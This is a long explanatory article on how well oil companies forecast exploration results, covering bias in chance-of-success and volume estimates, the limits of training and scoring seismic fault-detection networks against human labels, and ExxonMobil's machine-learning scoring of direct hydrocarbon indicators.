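Norway is making it easier to check companies' forecasts independently. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Wildcat wells more than 20 years old* is a public dataset of forecasts and results, and since January 2023 the directorate has been able to release companies' interpretations after five years instead of twenty. Complete datasets matter because famous failures are a biased sample. Energy Voice reported that Hurricane Energy expected 935 million barrels at Warwick Deep, west of Shetland, and found fewer than 10 million, but Westwood had identified that prospect as an outlier.

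### Why companies underrate the chance and overrate the volume

Part of the pattern may come from how success is defined. Suppose a company gives each of ten prospects a 30 per cent chance of holding at least 10 million barrels, and expects those that do to average 60 million. It drills all ten, and three wells find 60 million barrels each while two others find 2 million each. By the company's definition of success, both forecasts were exactly right. But a regulator who counts every find would record a success rate of 50 per cent against a forecast of 30, and an average discovery of 37 million barrels against a forecast of 60 million.

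One gap in the Norwegian data, according to Veding, is that the directorate does not know whether operators' forecasts are for any discovery or only one above a minimum size, or what that minimum is. Exxon developed a definition of discovery with a minimum size decades ago. Milkov thinks the Mexican forecasts were for any oil or gas that would flow, but the regulator never said so. The definition alone would explain the difference between forecasts and results in Mexico only if 18 of the 46 discoveries were too small to count.

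Small errors also compound because teams calculate both the chance of success and the volume by multiplying several estimates. In the earlier example, the team's three probabilities gave a 0.28 chance of success. If the team had set each one 0.1 too low out of caution, the right answer would have been 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.43. For the volume, teams multiply the volume of rock, the share of it that is reservoir, the share of the reservoir that is pore space, the share of the pore space that holds oil and the share of the oil they can recover. A team that is 10 per cent too high on all five will overestimate the volume by 61 per cent.

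Companies also misjudge which factor is most likely to fail. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Analysing dry exploration wells* compared the main risk that operators named before drilling with the reasons they gave for dry targets. In the Norwegian Sea, operators named source as the main risk for 22 per cent of targets, but it failed in more than 40 per cent. Traps worked more often than operators had predicted.

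Incentives might explain why teams are cautious about the chance of success but hopeful about the volume. Teams inside a company compete for the drilling budget, and a large volume estimate helps to sell a prospect. A high chance of success would help too, but it is riskier for the person who states it, because a dry hole is obvious as soon as the well is finished, while a disappointing volume may take years of appraisal to establish. This account is plausible but hard to test. Milkov says many companies quietly encourage explorers to sell their prospects, but concedes that the evidence is anecdotal.

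People in the industry disagree about whether companies overestimate or underestimate their chance of success. Marc Bond (2024), in *Bias and Uncertainty*, lists an inflated chance of success among the typical signs of overconfidence. (Marc Bond is a consultant, not the Bond who ran the interpretation experiments.) The look-backs show that companies underestimate their chance of finding any oil or gas. Both could be right if companies underestimate the chance of a discovery but overestimate the chance that it will be worth developing. We would expect the second error if they overestimate volumes.

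Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number heard, can make a volume estimate too high or too low. Marc Bond describes an experiment by Welsh, Bratvold and Begg in which 187 people with an average of 13 years in the industry estimated the world's proved oil reserves. Those who started from a high figure gave estimates more than twice as large, on average, as those who started from a low one. Large fields are the ones people remember, and a team that starts from the size of the largest one nearby could overestimate its own prospect in the same way.

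Petroleum engineers were already giving ranges that were too narrow in the 1970s. In *The difficulty of assessing uncertainty* (1976), E. C. Capen asked them ten general-knowledge questions. They had to answer each with a range that they were 30, 50, 80, 90 or 98 per cent confident would contain the truth. By Marc Bond's summary, only about 20 to 40 per cent of the ranges contained the answer, and people had trouble making a 98 per cent range much wider than a 30 per cent one. Experts did no better. According to an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), Capen connected this habit with the industry's huge cost overruns and low returns.

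Drilling results look similar to those from trivia questions. Westwood compared forecasts with results for 220 discoveries made since 2008. It found that 28 per cent were smaller than the low estimate, when only 10 per cent should be, and 78 per cent were smaller than the middle estimate, when half should be. The ranges were fairly wide, with the high estimate averaging about eight times the low one. Some of the shortfall would appear even without bias, because companies drill the prospects that look best.

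### Has feedback improved the forecasts?

The evidence that forecasts have improved comes mainly from individual companies. Marc Bond, Citron and Weaver say in *Recommended practices in exploration assurance* that Chevron's forecasts improved after it introduced assurance teams, which review the estimates for a prospect independently of the people who made them. They also describe eight years of results from a company covered in a retrospective on Amoco and BP. The company drilled at least 28 exploration wells a year, and in each of the first three years it found less than the volume it had estimated it had an 80 per cent chance of reaching. It then offered its technical staff a reward if the year's total landed near the middle of the forecast, and the results for the next three years fell within the limits that management had set.

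In the seventh year the company found far more than it expected. A review traced the error to two of that year's 48 wells, where the interpreters had made the same mistake in converting travel time to depth. The company corrected the method everywhere, and the eighth year's result was back within the limits.

That is what learning from feedback should look like, although there was no comparison group. The reward was for results between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the forecast. A perfectly calibrated company would land in that range in only four years out of ten, so a few good years prove little. Bond, Citron and Weaver also work for Rose & Associates, a consultancy that advises oil companies on these reviews. But they are open about the industry's overall record. Their compilation of fourteen studies, with data from the mid-1980s to 2015, shows far too many discoveries near or below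 the bottom of the forecast range.

Milkov concludes that forecasts have not improved in 30 years, based partly on a comparison of three countries.

| Wells | Average forecast chance | Success rate | Volume found, as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1990–2002 (300 wells) | 29% | 45% | 55% |
| Netherlands, 2005–2018 (126) | 53% | 64% | 70% |
| Mexico, 2019–2021 (80) | 35% | 58% | 89% |

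Companies underestimated the chance of success in all three, most severely in the latest. The comparison is weak evidence of a trend, because different companies were drilling in different rocks, but it does show that the problem persisted decades after Capen described it. In May 2025, FORCE still promised real-world data on "persistent bias in volume estimates" in its announcement for the *Decision Quality Seminar* (2025).

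A company's ability to detect bias in its forecasts depends partly on how many wells it drills. A large company that drills dozens a year under one set of rules can spot a bias and correct it. A small one may drill only 20 in several years. If it forecasts a 35 per cent chance of a discovery each time, it should expect seven discoveries, give or take about two, so even ten discoveries would not clearly show that it was too pessimistic. Westwood notes that the fall in exploration after the 2014 oil-price crash made this shortage of wells worse.

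The feedback may also not reach the people who need it. In a 2019 survey of 36 companies and government agencies, Marc Bond, Citron and Weaver found that assurance teams did not always share their comparisons with the technical staff. Milkov knows of no company that tracks how well individual explorers forecast, and suggests that companies rely on people with seniority and reputation when they should find out who forecasts well.

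Hesthammer and Gebauer (2014), in *WellBet*, describe a small game in which students and the staff of Atlantic Petroleum Norge, including people from IT and accounting, predicted the results of Norwegian wells. The staff correctly predicted whether there would be a commercial discovery in 79 per cent of 19 wells, and the students in 72 per cent of 18. The company's exploration manager scored 89 per cent. But only six of the staff's 19 wells were commercial discoveries, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 68 per cent. The staff beat that score by two wells and the manager by four.

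## What do AI interpreters learn from when nobody knows the right answer?

An AI that marks faults is usually a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on examples labelled with the answers it should reproduce. Wells test too few faults to supply many of these labels, so developers use synthetic images, in which they placed the faults themselves, or real images on which interpreters have drawn the faults. They have also begun to train large networks mostly on unlabelled images, a shift that *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* (2026) dates to 2024 and 2025.

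### How a network learns to mark a fault

The developer first cuts the seismic data into pieces that fit in the computer's memory, such as squares of 256 by 256 pixels, and rescales the echo strengths to make surveys comparable. Each piece has a label of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel on a fault and a 0 everywhere else.

The network combines the values around each pixel using its weights, repeats this through many layers, and produces a number p between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Developers treat p as the probability of a fault. A formula called the loss then measures how far p is from the label y. A common choice is cross-entropy:

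L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If the label is 1, the loss is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 2.3 for an output of 0.1. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts every weight slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next pieces. After thousands of such steps, the network's output resembles the labels. The developer then tests the network on pieces not used in training.

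Faults fill so little of an image that this can go wrong. In *CRACKS*, the set of fault labels mentioned earlier, an expert's marks cover about 2.5 per cent of the pixels. A network that answered "no fault" everywhere would be right for the other 97.5 per cent. Developers therefore often make errors on fault pixels cost more. They also use the Dice coefficient, which ignores the empty background. If the network marks P pixels, the interpreter marks G, and B pixels appear in both, then

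Dice = 2B / (P + G).

Identical drawings score 1, and drawings that never overlap score 0.

Nothing in this procedure refers to the rock. The loss falls when the output matches the label, whether or not a fault is there.

### Invented rock with known faults

Synthetic images have exact labels. Swaminadhan, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 10,000 blocks of simulated rock for *GeoFWI3D*. For each block, their program stacks 20 to 40 layers and bends them. In half of the blocks, it also cuts the layers with 4 to 12 faults and shifts the rock along each one. It then calculates the echo from every boundary and blurs the result so that it looks like a seismic image.

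A network trained this way learns the kinds of faults the programmers thought of. Swaminadhan and colleagues trained two identical networks, one on 200 blocks from their own set and the other on 200 from FaultSeg3D, a widely used set of 220 synthetic blocks from 2019. They then tested both on new blocks from each set. They scored the results with the F1 score, which is the same as the Dice coefficient when applied to individual points in the image.

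| Trained on | Score on FaultSeg3D | Score on GeoFWI3D |
|---|---|---|
| FaultSeg3D | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| GeoFWI3D | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The network trained on FaultSeg3D found only 22 per cent of the fault points in the GeoFWI3D blocks. Bad labels can't explain the drop, because all four tests had exact labels. Swaminadhan and colleagues attribute it to a lack of intersecting faults in FaultSeg3D. Performance could drop further on real rock, given how much it dropped between two kinds of synthetic rock.

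They also ran both networks on F3, a real survey in the Dutch part of the North Sea. The network trained on their own blocks drew a dense, connected system of faults, while the other drew fragments. Swaminadhan and colleagues treat the gaps as missed faults, although they acknowledge that F3 has no definitive answer to compare with. The denser system isn't necessarily more accurate, because a network trained on many intersecting faults might also draw connections that do not exist.

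Synthetic images also leave out some of the errors in real ones. Simulating a whole seismic survey for each of 10,000 blocks would have taken too much computing, so the program blurs the echoes at their true positions. The images therefore contain none of the false domes or misplaced faults that using the wrong speed of sound can produce.

### One geophysicist, eight students and 26 novices

CRACKS uses labels that people drew on F3. Researchers at Georgia Tech and their colleagues divided part of the survey into 400 vertical slices, and a geophysicist marked 7,636 faults on them. Eight "practitioners", graduate students who had worked with seismic data but had not specifically labelled faults, marked the same slices. Another 26 people, novices recruited online and trained with a five-minute video, also marked them. Everyone recorded whether they were certain of each fault.

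| Labeller | Faults marked per person | Share marked as certain |
|---|---|---|
| Geophysicist | 7,636 | 11% |
| Practitioners | about 6,000 | 24% |
| Novices | about 6,800 | 48% |

The geophysicist was certain of only 850 faults. (The text of *CRACKS* gives 14.5 per cent, but that is the share for the 815 faults set aside for training.) The groups with more training were less certain, perhaps because they knew more ways to misread a fault. But the lowest figure came from a single geophysicist, so it could also reflect that person's caution.

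The researchers paid the labellers a bonus for labelling a slice the same way when they saw it again. They couldn't reward accuracy because nobody knew where the faults really were.

They then trained a standard object detector to draw a box around each fault, and scored it against 6,821 of the geophysicist's faults. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the geophysicist's box was more than half the total area the two covered. The score, called mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1.

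| Labels used for training | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Novices (average) | 0.219 |
| Practitioners (average) | 0.278 |
| Novices and practitioners combined | 0.354 |
| Geophysicist only | 0.425 |
| Novices, then geophysicist (average) | 0.460 |
| Practitioners, then geophysicist (average) | 0.466 |

Training a network on cheap labels first seems to help when there are few expert ones. But the network trained only on the geophysicist's labels saw 40 slices, while the others saw all 400, including the test slices. Although those test slices came with other people's labels, seeing them in training may account for part of the gain of about 0.04.

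The scores measure agreement with one geophysicist, who was uncertain about 89 per cent of the faults in the test. The researchers counted certain and uncertain marks alike. They also told the geophysicist to use only the images, without the well data and specialised software that an interpreter would normally have. A low score for the novices' network therefore shows that it disagreed with the geophysicist, but not how many real faults it missed.

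### Large models that train without labels

Self-supervised training avoids the shortage of labels by setting the network a task whose answer is already in the data. In *The NCS-Model*, Ordoñez, Forgaard and colleagues (2026) used 829 blocks (27 terabytes) of seismic data from the Norwegian shelf. In the simplest version, they divided each image into 196 patches, hid 85 per cent of them, and trained the network to fill in the hidden patches from the rest. To do this well, a network has to learn how layers continue, bend and break. But the training only checks its predictions against the image, so it can't show whether the network has identified the rock correctly.

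The next step uses labels. Ordoñez and colleagues froze the network, used it to turn each patch into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on those lists. For salt, the classifier needed only 200 labelled points.

Ordoñez and colleagues then scored the results against more labels. For flat spots, which are possible direct hydrocarbon indicators, the labels came from an interpreter's outline of a reservoir. For injectites, bodies of sand forced into the surrounding layers, the labels came from another AI model, so a high score means only that the two models produced similar results. The researchers acknowledge that subjective labels can hide small differences between models.

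In *SeisDFE*, published in November 2026, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with seven billion weights, on 5.34 million unlabelled images from more than 500 seismic volumes. They started from DINOv3, a model trained on ordinary photographs. Two copies of the network received different crops of the same image, and training made one copy's description of its crop more like the other's.

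This greatly reduced the need for labels on some tasks. With only two labelled slices of F3, the model mapped rock types through the whole volume with a score of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for DINOv3. The score is the area where the prediction and the label overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the rock types.

The extra training did not help with faults. On 1,350 images that people had interpreted, the seismic model scored 0.737 and DINOv3 scored 0.756. Guo and colleagues suggest that marking faults depends more on fine resolution than on recognising broad patterns, because faults are narrow, local breaks. Since the difference is small and the labels are uncertain, the scores are weak evidence of which model finds more real faults.

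Guo and colleagues also used the frozen model to learn faults from synthetic images and then applied it to real surveys. They had no complete labels for those surveys, so they judged the results by eye. They liked the more continuous faults their model drew, but continuity is weak evidence here for the same reason it was in the GeoFWI3D test on F3.

### Networks pick up their labellers' habits

Quesada, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried more than 200 training set-ups in *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models*, the largest comparison of fault-marking networks. They combined eight network designs with the datasets FaultSeg3D, CRACKS and Thebe, the last of which is a survey off north-western Australia with 1,803 labelled slices. They had little real data to choose from because, of the 74 datasets researchers have used for this task, only four real ones have public images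 and labels.

Developers often train a network on a large dataset and then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on data from the area where they want to use it. This helped when the datasets were similar. U-Net, a standard design, reached a Dice score of 0.375 on CRACKS after training on FaultSeg3D and then CRACKS, compared with 0.333 after training on CRACKS alone. For Thebe, whose images have much lower contrast, the networks trained only on Thebe did best.

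Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the network needs for its original data, so it can destroy what the network learned first. Quesada and colleagues report losses of up to 75 per cent of the original Dice score when the datasets differ. Their detailed results include an even larger drop, from 0.333 to 0.028, when a U-Net trained on CRACKS was retrained on FaultSeg3D and tested again on CRACKS. A company that adapts a network to a new area should therefore keep the old version for the original area.

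The networks also copied the style of the faults they had trained on. On Thebe's test slices, networks trained only on Thebe drew on average 1.65 times the total length of fault that the interpreters had marked. After further training on CRACKS, where the faults are short and broken, they drew 0.56 times the interpreters' total on the same slices, a drop of about two-thirds.

Scores also depend on how people draw the labels. People draw faults as thick lines, which are easier for a network's line to overlap, so Quesada and colleagues thinned all the labels to the same width. They could not correct for faults that the labeller had left out, and they warn that a network may lose points for marking them. Suppose an image has ten faults of equal size and the labeller marks eight. An AI that marks all ten perfectly gets a Dice score of 2 × 8 / (10 + 8), or 0.89, while one that marks only the labeller's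 eight gets 1.

### Why a perfect AI scores worse than a copy

Suppose interpreters label many places as "fault" or "no fault", and 80 per cent of their labels are right. If AIs are scored against those labels, a perfect AI scores only 80 per cent, because it disagrees with every wrong label. An AI that copies every label, including the mistakes, scores 100 per cent, although only 80 per cent of its answers are right.

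For scores in between, we can work out how accurate the AI might be. Let q be the share of labels that are right and A the share of labels with which the AI agrees. If A and q add up to at least 1, the AI's true accuracy lies between A + q − 1 and 1 − |A − q|. For labels that are 80 per cent right, this gives:

| Score against the labels | Possible true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50–90% |
| 80% | 60–100% |
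| 90% | 70–90% |
| 95% | 75–85% |
| 100% | 80% |

If the AI scores 95 per cent, for instance, it must have matched a wrong label in at least 15 per cent of all cases, because only 80 per cent of the labels were right. It therefore can't be more than 85 per cent accurate.

A test against human labels cannot show that an AI detects better than the interpreters who made them, however large the test is. To show that, the whole range of accuracies consistent with the AI's score would have to lie above the interpreters' own accuracy, q, which is 80 per cent here. The bottom of that range is A + q − 1, where A is the AI's rate of agreement with the labels. Since A can't exceed 1, the bottom can't exceed q. In practice the problem is worse, because nobody knows q for a real survey.

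This limits what the test can show, but the AI may still be better than its labels. If interpreters miss one in five faults at random, 80 per cent of faults that look alike will be labelled. A well-trained network will give all the similar faults, labelled or not, a probability of about 0.8, so a developer who accepts everything above 0.5 will recover the ones the interpreters missed. But if interpreters nearly always miss faults with small movements, the network will learn to leave those out, as a majority vote would.

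Asking interpreters for more labels where they disagree can make better use of their time, but the new labels are still opinions. To show that an AI is better than its labellers, a developer needs answers that don't depend on their opinions, such as drilling results that the developer withholds from the AI. Wells used this way are called blind wells.

### What does 80 per cent confidence mean?

A company can use a network's output as the probability that a fault exists only if the output is calibrated, but the outputs of deep networks are often too high or too low. In *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications*, Mosser and Zabihi Naeini (2021) tested ways to correct this by averaging several versions of a network.

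The most direct way to get several versions of a network is to train each one separately, from different random starting weights. In this case there were three. Two other methods take less computation because they get several versions from one training run. Concrete Dropout switches off random parts of the network for each prediction, and SWAG samples weights from around those that the training settles on. Both of these methods gave well-calibrated probabilities. Comparing the versions also helps to explain why a prediction is uncertain. If their predictions differ widely, more training data may help. If they all give a probability of about 0.5, the image itself is probably ambiguous.

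Mosser and Zabihi Naeini measured calibration on synthetic images, where they could compare the predicted probabilities with the true faults. They could not run the same check on real surveys.

A developer can calibrate a network against interpreters' labels instead, but its output then estimates how often interpreters mark a fault rather than how often a fault is there. This is because cross-entropy is lowest when p equals the share of similar pixels that the labellers marked. A network trained on the drawings from Bond and colleagues' 2007 experiment, and perfectly calibrated to them, would give a probability of about 0.69 to the fault segment that 69 per cent of the participants noticed, although the fault was certainly there. The same network would be confidently wrong about any feature that nearly every interpreter misreads.

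The remedy for rare faults can distort the probabilities further. If errors on fault pixels cost w times as much, and labellers mark a share f of the pixels that look a certain way, the output with the lowest loss is

p = wf / (wf + 1 − f).

When faults cover 2.5 per cent of the image, a developer who balances the two classes sets w, the weight on fault pixels, to 97.5/2.5, or 39. Pixels that labellers mark as faults one time in ten then get an output of 0.81. A developer who knows w can convert that output back to 0.1, but a user who sees only the finished fault map may read it as a four-in-five chance of a fault.

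Using the labellers' own confidence has not solved the problem either. *CRACKS* combined the novices' and practitioners' labels and gave 1.5 times the weight to those the labellers were certain about. A detector trained on these labels and then on the geophysicist's scored 0.425, no better than one trained on the geophysicist's labels alone. The problem remains open for the newest large models, and Guo and colleagues list uncertainty analysis as future work.

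### When the test lies next to the training data

A score can also be too high because the network trained on slices very similar to the test slices, a problem machine-learning researchers call leakage. The slices in CRACKS are about 25 metres apart, and a fault several kilometres long can cross a hundred or more of them, in almost the same position from one to the next. If a developer picks 15 per cent of the slices at random for testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test slice are also in the test is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2 per cent. Nearly every test slice is therefore next to one the network trained on, and the network can score well by repeating what the same interpreter drew there, including any mistakes.

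Quesada and colleagues reduced the problem by testing on the first 30 and last 30 slices of CRACKS and training on the 340 in the middle. This put most of the test slices hundreds of metres from the training data, though none was more than about 750 metres away. But the test and training slices came from the same survey, and the same geophysicist labelled them, so the results are little evidence of how the network would do in another basin.

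The Norwegian model's scores have a more direct form of leakage, because Ordoñez and colleagues included the labelled training points in the test. This hardly matters for salt, where they were 200 of 27,347 points, but for injectites they were 11,623 of 58,230, or a fifth. One of the two classifiers gives each point the majority label of the five most similar training points, so when it is tested on a training point, that point's own label counts towards the prediction.

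All the models in that comparison had this advantage, so it affects the scores more than the ranking. But the test areas may also overlap the Norwegian data that Ordoñez and colleagues used to train their own models without labels, which could favour those models over DINOv3. Their best model also came first on Penobscot, a survey off Canada. That is better evidence, although they caution that one outside survey is not enough. Guo and colleagues kept all their real test surveys out of the unlabelled training data.

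Because neighbouring slices are similar, a dataset also contains less variety than its number of images suggests. Guo and colleagues point out that the variety in their 5.34 million images depends mainly on the number of different surveys and types of structure. Likewise, the 60 test slices from CRACKS cover two strips of rock, each about 750 metres wide, so they provide far less evidence than 60 slices from 60 different surveys would.

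## Does machine scoring predict drilling results better than experts do?

The best published comparison comes from ExxonMobil, where people still study the seismic image of a prospect and rate its direct hydrocarbon indicators (DHIs), but an algorithm turns their ratings into a probability. Monigle, Hedayati and Goulding (2025), in *Integrated and improved direct hydrocarbon indicators*, report that the algorithm's probabilities match drilling results better than the experts' did. That is probably true, because the experts were too cautious. But most of the reported improvement came from changing what people rate, and the company has not published a test of the algorithm alone on new wells.

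### What the algorithm replaced

By January 2023 ExxonMobil had rated 1,008 prospects for DHIs, and 466 of them had wells. Under the system it had used since the 1990s, experts rated the quality of the indicators and their own confidence in the data. A matrix converted these ratings into a band of probabilities, and the experts picked a number within the band. Moderate quality and low confidence, for example, gave a band of 30 to 70 per cent. The company was risk-averse, and the experts picked such low numbers that prospects scoring above 40 per cent generally succeeded.

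The system struggled most off Guyana and Suriname, where prospects generally scored below 50 per cent although a high share of the wells succeeded. Many of the sands there are thin and nearly flat, which changes how a real oil field looks. Oil rests on a level surface of water, so in a tilted layer it thins out towards its lower edge over a horizontal distance of

d = t / tan θ,

where t is the vertical thickness of the layer and θ is its slope. For a 50-metre layer sloping at 20 degrees, d is about 140 metres, and the bright reflection stops sharply. At 1 degree, d is nearly 2.9 kilometres, so the reflection fades gradually. The old system marked a prospect down for that gradual edge, even though a real field of that shape would have one.

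After an audit in 2018, the company changed the attributes that interpreters rate. It removed the absolute brightness of the reflection and how brightness varies with the angle of the sound, because neither had predicted success in its worldwide data. It also removed the confidence ratings, which had not predicted success either. Interpreters now rate five attributes.

| Attribute | What the interpreter rates |
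|---|---|
| Anomaly strength | How strongly the suspected oil or gas stands out |
| Lateral contrast | How different it looks from the same layer to the side |
| Fit to structure | How closely its lower edge follows a depth contour |
| Fluid contact reflection | Whether a flat reflection marks the top of the water |
| Termination | How abruptly it ends at its lower edge |

They judge the last three against what a trap of that shape should show, so a gradual edge no longer counts against a nearly flat prospect.

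In 2021 the company switched to a supervised machine-learning algorithm for the final step. The algorithm learns from past prospects with known outcomes, so to train it, interpreters re-rated 185 of the drilled prospects on the new attributes. Limited access to old seismic data kept them from re-rating more.

The algorithm works only from these ratings, not from the image. If an interpreter misses a flat reflection or mistakes a coal bed for gas, the algorithm receives the wrong rating and cannot correct it.

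### How much of the gain came from the machine?

Monigle and colleagues report a Brier score for each stage. (Lower is better.)

| Attributes | Who chose the probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Experts | 0.22 |
| New | Experts | 0.17 |
| New | Algorithm | 0.14 |

The new attributes account for 0.05 of the total improvement of 0.08, and the algorithm for 0.03.

A simple baseline for these scores is a forecaster who gives every prospect the overall success rate, p. That forecaster's Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if half the prospects succeed and 0.22 if two-thirds do. Monigle and colleagues do not state the success rate of the prospects they scored, but two-thirds is plausible. In the company's 1994–2015 look-back, half the wildcats succeeded, and DHI prospects succeeded twice as often as the others. If the two kinds were equally common, about two-thirds of the DHI wells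 succeeded.

In that case, the experts' old scores were no more accurate than a constant forecast. The machine's 0.14 would still beat any constant forecast if between 17 and 83 per cent of the prospects succeeded.

Part of the machine's gain probably comes from correcting the experts' known pessimism. As with the Mexican forecasts, a fairer comparison would first adjust the experts' numbers for that bias, but Monigle and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

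Exxon's experts could already separate good prospects from poor ones before the merger with Mobil. Rudolph, Fahmy and Stober reported in *Direct Hydrocarbon Indicators* that prospects with good DHI support succeeded 60 to 90 per cent of the time, and those with poor support or none 10 to 40 per cent. If the actual rates were the midpoints, 75 and 25 per cent, and the groups were equal in size, a forecaster who used just those two numbers would have scored 0.19. The comparison with 0.22 is rough because the prospects were different, but it suggests that the experts often recognised a good indicator and then gave it too low a number.

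Chance may also account for some of the gain. If the company scored all 185 prospects both ways, and the difference in squared error had a standard deviation of 0.15 across prospects, the standard error of the gain would be 0.15/√185, or about 0.011. A true gain of either 0.01 or 0.05 would then be hard to rule out.

### Liza, before and after

ExxonMobil's 2015 discovery at Liza, off Guyana, shows what the new attributes change. Before drilling, the interpreters had no nearby well to calibrate the seismic data against, so their confidence was low. The reflection was strong, but its brightness varied with angle in a way that lowered its score under the old system. Its edge fitted the structure poorly, and no flat reflection marked the base of the oil. For a prospect with so little local evidence, the old matrix allowed a score of 20 to 50 per cent, and the experts chose 40. The new system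 gives Liza 70 per cent.

The higher number reduces Liza's squared error from 0.36 to 0.09. But ExxonMobil changed the attributes partly because the old ones had underrated discoveries off Guyana, so we should expect the new system to rate Liza highly. To judge the change, we would also need to know how much it raised the scores of similar prospects that turned out dry.

Other companies have underrated strong indicators too. Noble Energy gave Tamar, a gas prospect in the eastern Mediterranean, a 40 per cent chance of success, and it became a major discovery. Henry Pettingill, who worked on it, told AAPG that the forecast should have been much higher because the indicator was so good. The company went on to drill eight wildcats in the same play, a group of prospects that depend on similar geology, and all eight succeeded. However, people retell stories like this because the wells succeeded.

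### Did the forecasters already know the answers?

A model can reproduce the outcomes it trained on and still predict new ones less accurately. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, trained several models on prospects that oil companies had pooled. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It correctly predicted the outcome of every prospect in its training set, but of only 75 per cent of the prospects outside it.

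ExxonMobil's paper does not specify whether the 0.14 score was measured on prospects outside the training set. If it wasn't, the score on new prospects would probably be worse, possibly worse than the experts' 0.17.

Hindsight may explain some of the gain from the new attributes. Interpreters re-rated the 185 prospects after drilling, and Monigle and colleagues do not say whether the interpreters knew the results. Someone who knows that a well found oil may see a blurred edge as what the trap should produce, but see the same edge as a bad sign if the well was dry. The company also chose its attributes by checking which ones had tracked success in its own database, so some may be less predictive on new wells.

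The blind test that Monigle and colleagues describe does not settle these doubts, because it concerns the company's rule for combining DHI scores with other geological evidence. For Liza, the benchmark for that rule used the experts' 40 per cent, not a machine score.

The company also changed what the score predicts. The old score gave the probability that the supposed boundary between oil or gas and water was real, however small the accumulation above it. The new score gives the probability of geological success, which requires a minimum amount of oil or gas. If the company judged all three versions against geological success, the algorithm was the only one trained on that outcome.

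An ExxonMobil patent provides better evidence that a machine can predict outcomes that were not in its training data. Steffen, MacDonald and Zhang (2021), in *Direct hydrocarbon indicators analysis informed by machine learning processes*, describe a random forest that scored each drilled prospect after training on all the others. The experts had almost never given a score below 10 per cent or above 80, and their scores for successful prospects were spread widely around 65 per cent. The machine's scores for successes were most often 85 per cent, with many at 95, and its scores for failures were most often below 10.

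That is a large increase in discrimination, and the machine scored each prospect without access to its drilling result. But Steffen and colleagues used the older attributes and did not give a Brier score. They also trained the machine to predict accumulations large enough to be economic, whereas the experts had estimated whether the indicator was valid, so the two predictions were of slightly different things.

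Testing a model by leaving out one prospect at a time can still leak information about the outcome. If a company has drilled ten similar prospects in one basin, the model can learn from nine how the tenth is likely to turn out. It may also learn from wells drilled years after the one it is predicting, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Mineral exploration has the same problem because drill holes cluster around earlier targets. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) notes that random splits between training and test data inflate measured performance there.

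### Scores that drift and prospects that stay undrilled

ExxonMobil's scores can change as the company adds prospects to the database. A prospect might score 60 per cent in one year and 50 per cent a few years later, even though nobody has changed its ratings. Anyone checking the forecasts needs the score the company recorded before drilling, because a score calculated after the prospect's result has been added to the training data is not a forecast.

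Low scores are poorly tested. ExxonMobil's database contains fewer than ten successful wells on prospects with weak DHI support, and Monigle and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the lower end of the scale uncertain. If a company had drilled 30 such prospects and three had succeeded, the observed success rate would be 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 27 per cent. The company could not tell from those wells whether the right forecast for its next weak prospect was 5 per cent or 20 per cent.

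The difference could determine whether the company drills. If it rejects a prospect because of a wrong 5 per cent estimate, it won't drill a well that could reveal the mistake. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

### What the industry's pooled prospects add

Since 2001 a consortium run by the consultancy Rose & Associates has collected more drilled prospects than any one oil company could easily assemble alone, and has rated their direct hydrocarbon indicators (DHIs) on a common scale from 1 to 5. *Relating Seismic Interpretation to Reserve / Resource Calculations* (Roden, Forrest and Holeywell, 2012) describes 217 of these prospects, about half of which were dry. *Lessons Learned from a 10 year Industry-wide DHI Consortium* (Roden, Forrest and Holeywell, 2013) reports that the consortium's checklist had 26 to 37 characteristics. AAPG reported that by 2025 the database had grown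 to 405 wells, with a success rate of 53 per cent.

The consortium combines the ratings into a DHI index. Nearly all prospects with an index above 20 per cent succeeded, but the consortium had used the same drilling results to develop the index, so new wells would be a harder test.

The consortium's findings only partly support ExxonMobil's choice of attributes. Fit to structure was the best guide to success in both of the main rock settings the consortium studied, and ExxonMobil kept that attribute. The consistency of the reflection across the prospect ranked second in one setting and third in the other, but ExxonMobil tried a similar attribute and dropped it as the least predictive. The two attributes may be defined differently, and with a few hundred wells, a ranking can also change by chance.

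The dry holes show why even the best possible predictions from the ratings would sometimes be wrong. Roden and colleagues report that 49 per cent of these wells found sand full of water, and 23 per cent found only a little gas, which can look like a field in seismic data. Four of the wells with a little gas even had flat reflections, apparently left by older accumulations. An algorithm can learn how often such prospects fail, but it has to give two prospects with the same ratings the same probability of success.

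Researchers at Georgia Tech have tested several models on the consortium's data. Mustafa and AlRegib (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Hydrocarbon Prospect Risking*, randomly divided 258 prospects into equal training and test sets. Their three models correctly predicted the outcomes of 75, 77 and 81 per cent of the test prospects. In the later study by Chowdhury and colleagues, the models correctly predicted 71 to 75 per cent of the outcomes for 101 test prospects. Always predicting success would be correct about 53 per cent of the time if the test sets had the same success rate as the whole database.

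The models therefore learned something, but perhaps mainly to rely on the consortium's estimates. Both studies included the consortium's final probability of success among the inputs. Mustafa and AlRegib found that this probability and the DHI index influenced the predictions most. In one version of Chowdhury and colleagues' random forest, that probability appears to have ranked first among the inputs in 100 of the 101 test cases. Neither study reports how often the consortium's probability alone would have been right, so we can't tell whether machine learning improved on it.

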